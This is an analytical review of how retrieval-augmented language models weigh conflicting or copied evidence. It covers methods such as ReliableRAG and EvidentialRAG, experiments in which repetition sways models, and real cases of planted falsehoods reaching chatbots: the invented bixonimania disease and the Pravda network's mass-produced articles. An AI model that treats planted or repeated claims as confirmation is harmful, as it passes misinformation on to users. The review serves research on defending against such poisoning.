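
If extraction is right 91.4% of the time and judgement 92% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both steps succeed on only about 84% of claims. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different models and tasks, and it leaves out failed searches.

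Training mostly improved the decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should refuse and few of the others. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, and trained models scored at least 0.826. Plain accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, because a model that never refused would still have made the right decision on 82.6% of the questions.

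The trained models scored higher than the untrained models at reaching the right conclusion in only 7 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers gave the trained models correct notes on each document, the models' claims had better support and citations in every comparison. Telling the models the correct type of conflict helped only slightly, mainly with handling the disagreement appropriately. Misreading individual documents therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to a well-supported answer than misidentifying the type of conflict.

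A perfect score for support doesn't mean that an answer is true. Mishra and colleagues point out that their labels describe the supplied evidence rather than the facts about the world. If every document repeats a misconception, a model can cite them all correctly and still be wrong.

### Choosing between conflicting documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, a method that gives each document to a separate copy of a model. The copies answer from their own documents and debate, and another model combines the results. The paper also introduced RAMDocs, a test set in which documents may conflict because a question is ambiguous or because some documents are wrong. A good system should give several answers to an ambiguous question but leave out the false ones. The paper reports that MADAM-RAG improved results on RAMDocs and on standard tests,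 and that it worked best when the documents conflicted a lot.

*Architecture Matters* (2026) studied planted falsehoods using MADAM-RAG, which gives each document its own model and has the models debate. In one setting, one model had a false document and nine had correct ones. A debate has a good chance of reaching the right answer in that case, but copies of a false document would each get their own model too. If eight of the ten documents copied one false report, eight models would start the debate with the same false claim. *Architecture Matters* also describes Astute RAG, which groups the documents and the model's own knowledge by whether they agree, then picks the most reliable group, though it still needs some way to tell which group that is.

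*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual statements instead of whole documents. A model breaks each document into short statements and rates their credibility from 0 to 10. For example, it should reject the statement that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, even though Einstein and the prize are both real. The system then ranks the statements, weighting credibility at 60% and relevance at 40%, and links the best ones into a chain that answers the question.

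The researchers tested the method on 1,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one document. With ordinary retrieval, adding one false document for each question cut Llama3-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 19.3%. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy different methods recovered, first with true credibility scores that the researchers supplied and then with scores from a model.

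| Method, with one false document | True scores supplied | Model assigns the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model each document's score | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Discard low-scoring documents | not listed | 38.6% |
| ReliableRAG, using the extracted statements | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, using the original documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

ReliableRAG clearly helps when the system already knows which documents are false, but a real system doesn't know this. When a model scored the documents, ReliableRAG's better version beat simply discarding low-scoring documents by only 1.7 points, although the gap was about 5 points for the two other models tested. The scoring model may also share the error it is meant to catch. It judges statements by how credible they seem, so it could give a popular misconception a high score and its correction a low one.

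### Reporting a conflict

Hossain and colleagues built EvidentialRAG, a system that can report a disagreement instead of resolving it. A small model identifies which answer each passage supports and rates how strongly. For a strong passage, 80% of the weight might go to one answer, with 20% left uncommitted. The system then combines the passages one at a time and converts part of any conflict into uncertainty.

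Suppose one such passage says that the bridge opened in 1932 and another says 1923. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The system adds 60% of that conflict to the weight that both passages left uncommitted, which is 0.2 × 0.2:

uncertainty = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 42%

The remaining weight goes equally to the two years. The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 35%, declines to answer if it is 65% or more, and otherwise explains that the sources disagree, as it would here.

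Suppose the search also returns a copy of the passage that gives 1923. If the system adds the copy last, the uncertainty falls to 22% and the system answers 1923. If the passage that gives 1932 comes last, the uncertainty is 47% and the system still reports the disagreement. The formula therefore doesn't discount copies, and the order of the passages can determine whether the system answers with a copied falsehood. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats all passages as equally reliable, and suggest adding information about their credibility and origin.

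On questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, the filtering method that Yalavarthi rebuilt. EvidentialRAG recognised and explained 51.2% of real conflicts, up from 35.2%. Hossain and colleagues call this "conflict resolution", but doing so doesn't require the system to find out which side is right.

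The system also declined to answer more often, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1%. If none of those refusals contained a false statement, the share of actual answers containing one fell only from about 60% to 57%. Hossain and colleagues argue that the gain didn't come just from refusing, because a score for factual accuracy also rose. A test with higher thresholds supports this, with fewer false statements (32.1%) and fewer refusals (28.4%). Hossain and colleagues don't explain why refusing less often should reduce errors, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better judgement.

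### Grading everyone who handled a claim

A claim can change on its way to the user even if its source was right. One program may copy it from a web page, a model may summarise it, and another model may use the summary in an answer. Raja proposes recording this chain and grading every link. The approach is adapted from hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars assessed reports about the Prophet Muhammad by studying the reliability of each person who had passed them on.

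In Raja's framework, a chain is normally only as reliable as its weakest link, and a chain with a missing link gets a low grade. Agreement from an independent chain can raise the grade. The system separately checks for contradictions with claims it already holds. The grade and this check together determine whether the system uses the claim, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it.

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and introduced errors such as swapped digits and missing negations. None of the claims that the system used without review had been corrupted, but it used at most 4.8% of all claims in the main comparison. The contradiction check was too weak to produce a result on most real text, so most claims went unused. A simple baseline could use far more claims, with an error rate of about 15% to 16%, but the two systems never used the same share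 of claims, so the test doesn't show which is better.

The grades had problems too. The system correctly rejected a text-processing step that corrupted 15% of its claims, but then quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through it, most of which were presumably correct. It also failed to grade the worst step, which corrupted 18% of its claims, because too few of its claims appeared in the grading data.

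In separate tests, Raja checked whether agreement between independent chains would raise a low grade. The grade rose for all 603 matching pairs of sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and for all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. Raja says the Wikipedia test shows that the mechanics work but is not a clean test of independence, because authors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. The textbooks have different authors and publishers, but Raja did not use them to test whether the system would wrongly raise a grade. The framework also cannot detect when two separate authors repeat the same commonly accepted mistake.

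Another of Raja's experiments found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks. Human reviewers confirmed all 19 as contradictions, but none was an error. For example, one book gave momentum as mass times velocity, while another gave a different formula for light's momentum, and both are correct in their own domains. A system that always treated one side of a contradiction as false would have introduced mistakes into a correct collection.

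### The risk to a correct minority

Reliability scores can favour established outlets and suppress a minority that is right. Raja suggests giving new sources an initial grade based on their reputation, which would help well-known publishers. A little-known specialist may never publish enough checkable claims to earn a good grade. In truth discovery, a source that corrects a common misconception loses trust because it disagrees with the others.

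Always siding with the majority can give high average accuracy while correcting none of the mistakes that most sources share, which are the ones a model is most likely to have inherited. Suppose a single source contradicts all the others on 1,000 questions and is right on 50 of them. A system that always rejected the lone source would be right 95% of the time, but it would repeat the other sources' mistake on each of the 50 questions that the lone source got right.

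Trusting all sources equally would give planted falsehoods and careless websites more influence. Berti-Equille and colleagues argue that the web should leave room for dissent, and that the important task is to find out which sources depend on one another. Discounting copies helps a correct minority, because ten outlets that reprint one report count as one source while a separate investigation keeps its full weight. It doesn't help enough when several sources independently reached the same wrong conclusion.

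The objection is strongest against scores based on reputation or agreement. It is weaker against scores based on a source's past accuracy on questions settled by other means, especially if the system keeps separate scores for different subjects. Even then, past accuracy shouldn't outweigh direct evidence. If a small local website shows a photograph of the town's record with the year 1932, a system should give that more weight than the general reliability of a national newspaper that reports 1923. When no such evidence is available, the system can report both years and their sources, so that a low score doesn't hide the right answer.

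## Do models mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation?

Many models mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation. Churina and colleagues showed that repeating a falsehood in training text can change a model's answers, and repeating it in the prompt can have a similar effect, even though a copy doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Some recent models weigh copies correctly when the prompt states exactly how the reports are related, but there is much less evidence that they can work out those relationships themselves.

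### Measuring the effect of a source's name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received two tables about the same invented person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The sources, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and a social media user called @AthleticStub3286, were also invented, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them.

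A model could still prefer one version for reasons unrelated to its source, such as which table came first. The researchers therefore asked each question with and without source names and measured the difference:

effect of the sources = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when no sources are named. If this rises to 75% when answer A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, the effect is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes the preference the model already had. The researchers also ran every question with the tables in reverse order, because many of the models favoured the table in one position.

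All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information labelled as having no source. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

### Repetition without a new source

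Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media version more support than the government version. In some prompts a second account backed it, while in others the same account's table appeared twice. The table shows how much each change shifted the models' source preference compared with showing one account's table once.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts named above one table | 6.2 points |
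| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured the social media version, whether the copies came from one account or two. When two accounts shared a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government agency. Repeated text mattered far more than the number of sources. A reader counting sources would have ignored an account's second copy of its own table.

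The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, so reasoning first might have helped. Telling them to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities after seeing a table twice as the unchanged model gave after seeing it once. They also trained the copy to keep its original answers when nothing was repeated.

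They combined this training with a prompt about credibility and tested the model on source types it hadn't seen in training. When unsourced information appeared twice and a government agency contradicted it, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

The result is promising, but it comes from one small model. The training also aims to restore the model's original preference between sources, which helps only if the preferred source is right. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the repeated table would also have worked in their simple test. Copies are harder to recognise in real documents.

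### Copies in the news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how often news outlets publish the same text. They searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for articles that shared many five-word sequences, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many matching articles.

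In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 31 shared licensed articles, press releases or other republished material. The other 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages. Removing lines that appeared in many articles eliminated most of these errors and left the overall share at 18.9%.

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed every time on whether the articles depended on a common source. Although both worked on the study, their agreement suggests that most cases were clear.

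### Three reprints of one claim

Metales and colleagues next asked four models to judge claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Each report came from a different invented outlet. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, told they have one source | Three differently worded reports | Three differently worded reports, told they are rewrites of one story |
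|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The models had no way to tell which claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. Acceptance should have barely changed between one report and three copies, so a large rise is evidence that a model mistook repetition for confirmation. The rise was very large for Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, so its rate had little room to rise. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to be statistically clear.

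Even when phi4 could answer "unsure", it accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, so forcing the models to choose between true and false doesn't explain the result.

The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Schuster and colleagues found that Llama 3.2, like the other models they tested, favoured a version that one source repeated. Repetition can apparently sway a model in one task but not in another, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere.

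More copies weren't always more persuasive. With ten identical reports, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, but leaving these out raised its acceptance rate only to 61%. The experiment doesn't explain the rest of the drop.

### Following a label about independence

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0% is too low for copied reports. The model accepted 64% of claims after a single report, so it should have accepted about 64% again if it had been counting sources. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning.

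Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to rely on wording. It accepted every claim that had three differently worded reports. Different wording doesn't show that the reports are independent, since one person can rewrite the same report three times. Krishna, Harit and colleagues cite a test in which paraphrased repetition swayed models more than distinct documents did.

These results show that a model can respond to being told that reports share a source even if it can't work that out itself. Someone else must first trace the reports and describe them correctly, because a false statement that independent reports are copies could make the model reject true news. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms where the evidence came from. Falsely describing copies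 as independent was less effective and didn't clearly raise acceptance for any of the four models here.

### Newer models

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested newer models on problems with an exact answer. Each problem had two sources that each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source ranged from fully independent to always identical. The prompt gave all the relevant numbers, including how strongly the reports depended on one another.

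Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. For example, at a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, and both models gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies a weight of about 2.9 when the correct weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna generally gave reports too little weight, so it stayed closer to the starting probability. Haiku and Luna ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may account for some of the difference.

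Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only the first report from each source. This works when the later reports are copies, but it discards evidence when the errors in a source's reports are independent. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before three reports from one source support it. If the reports' errors are independent, the probability should rise to about 86%, but counting only the first report raises it to just 65%.

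When told to count each source once, Opus and Sol did so on all 744 problems with independent reports, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct ones. Haiku also did worse with this instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies. Giving the instruction regardless of whether reports are independent can therefore make a model less accurate if it already weighs evidence well.

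Real documents don't come with a stated correlation, so a model has to infer it from clues. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, and the researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

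When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 10 times out of 10. When asked in separate conversations to assess the claim using all the papers, it mistook the later STRIVE analysis for independent confirmation 5 times out of 5. The same thing happened with two other drug treatments, although GPT-5.5 always recognised an exact repeat. The direct question prompted the model to check for independence, while the broader task required it to check without being asked. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as further evidence that models don't always use the source information they recognise.

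In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues displayed trial identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial. Its errors fell from 4 out of 5 to none, and it still counted the independent trials. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. These are small tests, since repeating a question five times doesn't make it five separate cases. They also don't show whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would do better with the same papers.

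### Removing copies before a model judges the claim

A system can avoid relying on the model to recognize copies by grouping them first and showing the model only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles. In the versions with copies, each false claim appeared either in a widely reprinted article or in ten rewrites that phi4 made of one article. Llama 3.2 and phi4 then decided which claims to accept.

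| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

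The result for reprints is partly circular because the researchers chose those articles using the same software that later grouped them, which isn't a problem for the rewrites. The models read only the sentence containing the claim, so the test doesn't show how they would judge whole articles.

Removing the copies slightly reduced the number of true claims that phi4 accepted, but it reduced the number that Llama 3.2 accepted by nearly a third. Repetition had led Llama 3.2 to accept those true claims as well as false ones.

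The method also helps less when a model accepts the first report it receives. In an earlier simulation, removing copies lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied falsehoods only from 75% to 65%, compared with drops of 16 to 24 percentage points for the other three models. Acceptance of true claims fell by no more than 4.2 points on average for any of the four.

Three language models each reworded 200 articles, and the software that compared five-word sequences detected none of the rewritten copies. Metales and colleagues therefore compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in each pair of similar articles. They treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details in it were new.

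This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details, the test caught 74% of the rewrites. It identified only 17% of ordinary news articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add names and figures when they rework an agency story or press release. If ten reporters expand the same press release, a system using this test could still count most of their articles as separate sources.

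Missed copies matter even more if a system accepts any claim that appears in two groups, without asking a model to judge it. In the simulation, the detector recognised 92% of reprints. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and a single missed copy counts as a second source. So the rule accepted 57% of copied falsehoods. It also rejected the half of true claims that had only one independent source. The method of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava might find some of the missed copies, because it looks for shared mistakes across many claims.

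Removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets agreed on a falsehood without copying each other. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, ownership and publication times, as journalists do. Checking ownership could reveal some coordination, but not between unrelated outlets that had privately agreed on a story.

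## What happens when the sources carry the same mistake?

Comparing sources can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. Controlled experiments show that copied reports can sway a model. The same problem occurs on the open web, where people plant false stories, writers copy one another, and a whole scientific field can be wrong for decades. The correction usually comes from something outside the documents that agree, such as a hoaxer's admission, an older record, or a new measurement.

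### An invented eye disease

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore, pinkish eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into language models. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays much of his account.

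Her team published two blog posts and then two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that haven't been peer reviewed. The papers were obvious fakes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

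Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* reported that the search chatbot Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000. Some of the chatbots were answering direct questions about bixonimania, which assume that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

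Human researchers made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Cureus*, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. Hindustan Times reports that the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* contacted it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible but hard to confirm without comparing models that had access to the citation with models that didn't.

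Two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article supported the claim that the disease existed. All five depended on one person's invention, so together they were no stronger evidence than the first blog post alone.

The chatbots' answers were still inconsistent in March 2026. Perplexity described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. About a month after the *Nature* article, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. ChatGPT didn't recognise the term and suggested it might be a typo, slang or a joke.

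### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

A chatbot's false answer about bixonimania could be inherited from its training or imported from a page it found while answering. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax with training in mind, expecting the posts to enter Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But she also noted that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

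The dates suggest that at least the first answers came from live search. Το Βήμα's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, before the first preprint, which Straight Arrow News dates to 26 April. The blog posts had been online for only a few weeks when Copilot answered. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so Copilot probably found a post through a search.

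By 2026, either explanation was possible. The preprint server has removed both papers, but a model that trained on them earlier could still repeat the claim. A simple test is to ask the same model with search on and off. If it describes the disease as real with search off, it probably learned the falsehood in training, but if it does so only with search on, the error came from the search results. When ChatGPT later failed to recognise the term, it seems to have answered without searching, because a search would have found plenty of articles about the hoax. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 could have come from a planted page, or the model could have fabricated it.

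In 2024, a system could have caught the hoax without a second source on the disease, by searching for the author's university or reading the whole preprint, including the statement that the paper was made up. But a system may be less likely to make these checks when a source looks academic. Το Βήμα reports that Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School told journalists that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like a medical paper than when it looks like a social media post.

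Agreement between sources is less valuable when they share an origin, but that origin can still be reliable. A search for bixonimania now returns many articles explaining that it is fake, and these too all rely on one source, Osmanovic Thunström's admission. They are still good evidence, because she would know whether it is fake.

### Testing chatbots on false news

Bixonimania is only one case. Several organisations have tested how often chatbots with live search repeat false claims in the news, but their methods differ too much to compare the failure rates directly.

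NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly audits leading chatbots. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers ten of them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, using claims that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that it was investigating. It also began a separate benchmark of ordinary factual questions, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

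| Test | Subject | Kind of question | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Neutral, leading, and phrased as if by someone spreading the claim | While the claims were spreading |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories promoted by foreign states | Neutral and leading | Up to about seven months after a story appeared |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fake content and false claims online | Questions about the claims | Before and after Full Fact published a fact check |
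| Full Fact benchmark, 2026 | 22 factual and civic questions | The same questions every day | Ten weeks |

These differences could greatly affect the results. NewsGuard includes "malign actor" prompts, which imitate someone trying to produce propaganda, and NPR left them out. A chatbot that complies with such a prompt has failed to refuse a harmful request, but it hasn't necessarily mistaken the claim for the truth. NPR's stories were also older on average, so journalists had more time to publish corrections that a chatbot could find. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that models begin to cite such corrections as they appear, so repeating an audit weeks later can give different results.

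### What the NewsGuard figures measure

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. NewsGuard links both changes to live search, which gave chatbots material to answer questions they would once have declined.

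NewsGuard classifies each response as a repetition of the claim, a debunk or a non-response. If the figures are complete, the chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so correct answers increased too. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling.

Some chatbots changed much more than others. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated false claims 47% of the time. Claude's rate stayed at 10%, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Judging by the percentages, each chatbot probably gave 30 answers, so Gemini's increase would be from two false answers to five.

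The overall rate also varies a lot from month to month. It was 28% in June 2025, according to NewsGuard (2025), and 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). It then rose 15 percentage points from July to August, almost as much as it rose over the whole year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28%.

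Shared mistakes help explain why the figures are so unstable. In the August 2025 audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. If most of the chatbots can repeat the same fake, the result depends heavily on which claims NewsGuard chooses.

The June audit had 330 answers from 11 chatbots, which implies ten claims with three prompts each, or 33 answers per claim. If answers about the same claim had a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of sources would give 330/(1 + 32 × 0.3), or about 31 independent answers. A rate of 28% would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so even hundreds of answers can give an imprecise estimate.

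NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. Its business is judging the reliability of news sources, and it invites readers of its audits to ask about working with the company. Evidence that chatbots choose bad sources could help it win customers. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and NewsGuard offers researchers fresh claims and prompts for their own tests. But independent replications would be more useful than further audits by NewsGuard.

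### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's test included six chatbots with internet access, and each answered two questions about each of the 15 stories. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it started by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time.

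Pro-Kremlin outlets falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the premise. In another case, when asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to share an origin in Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

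NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. It passed if it had even one good relevant link, although a reader might have clicked on a bad one. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, even though this standard favored search engines.

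The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their search results debunked most of the false stories, but they did so less often than the chatbots and failed completely more often than the links. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Bing's usually didn't. This comparison is rough because Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the queries and Google for all but three.

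Google objected that many answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection has some force because NPR counted mixed answers as failures to debunk. For instance, Meta AI wrongly told users that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. Pro-Russian websites and state media had spread a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

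The companies have since changed some of the responses. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Repeating the same 30 questions would therefore be a poor test of how these systems handle new falsehoods.

### Errors from recent pages and old facts

The NewsGuard and NPR tests mainly measure errors that chatbots pick up from outside their training data. Most of the stories were probably too recent to be in that data, so a chatbot that repeated one must usually have taken it from a web page or from the question itself. A question such as "why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" supplies the falsehood even if the search finds nothing. The tests therefore can't show how often live search corrects a misconception learned in training.

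The result of cross-checking seems to depend on what the search can find. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give more false information when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. NPR reports a similar pattern for Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

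Searching in another language can sometimes find a correction. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that only a Turkish source had debunked some false stories, and that AI tools found that source and summarised it in English. Language can also limit the range of sources. A study in *Nature* found that models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media.

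Publishing a correction doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it. Full Fact got misinformation from multiple models both before and after it published fact checks of the claims. This test is useful because it follows the same claim over time, but calculating a correction rate would require a full count of right and wrong answers. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may help a great deal once they enter a model's training data.

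In Full Fact's benchmark, none of the models repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, but several presented outdated facts as current. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, some chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A system that counts the pages supporting each claim can choose an outdated one if more pages still carry it.

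### Circular citation

Sometimes a source seems to be confirmed by another that copied its claim. In 2008, a 17-year-old named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up as a joke. British newspapers later used the name, and the Wikipedia article then cited one of them as evidence for it, as Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had already named this process *citogenesis*.

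A reader who checked Wikipedia against the newspaper would have found that the two agreed. If the journalist copied the nickname from Wikipedia, though, the newspaper adds no evidence. Enough people repeated the nickname that it came into real use, but repetition can't make an invented disease real.

Dates can expose this kind of loop. Breves added the name before the newspapers used it, so they can't have been his source. An AI system could use Wikipedia's public edit history to find when a claim first appeared and whether the cited source is older. A newer source can still be right, but the system should look for evidence that its author didn't get the claim from Wikipedia.

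### AI-written pages as sources

AI systems can create a similar loop when they write pages that other AI systems later retrieve. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of 167 websites run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow. The websites had names like those of American newspapers and used AI to produce articles. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 32% of 570 answers, 152 times outright and 29 times with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds* reports that in many cases they cited Dougan's websites.

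Automation also makes it easy to publish the same false claim thousands of times. NewsGuard reports that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them written by AI, to spread 207 false claims, an average of about 17,400 articles per claim. No honest investigation could produce that many articles, so a system that counts pages would nearly always accept the network's claims.

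Blocking the websites may not be enough. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025, but then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. A system that blocks a source therefore needs to trace the claim as well as the web address.

The amount of AI-written text in ordinary search results is harder to measure. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles on the web, but only about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. These estimates rely on detection software, which makes mistakes, and an AI-written article isn't necessarily false. Still, the estimates suggest that search engines filter out much, but not all, of this text.

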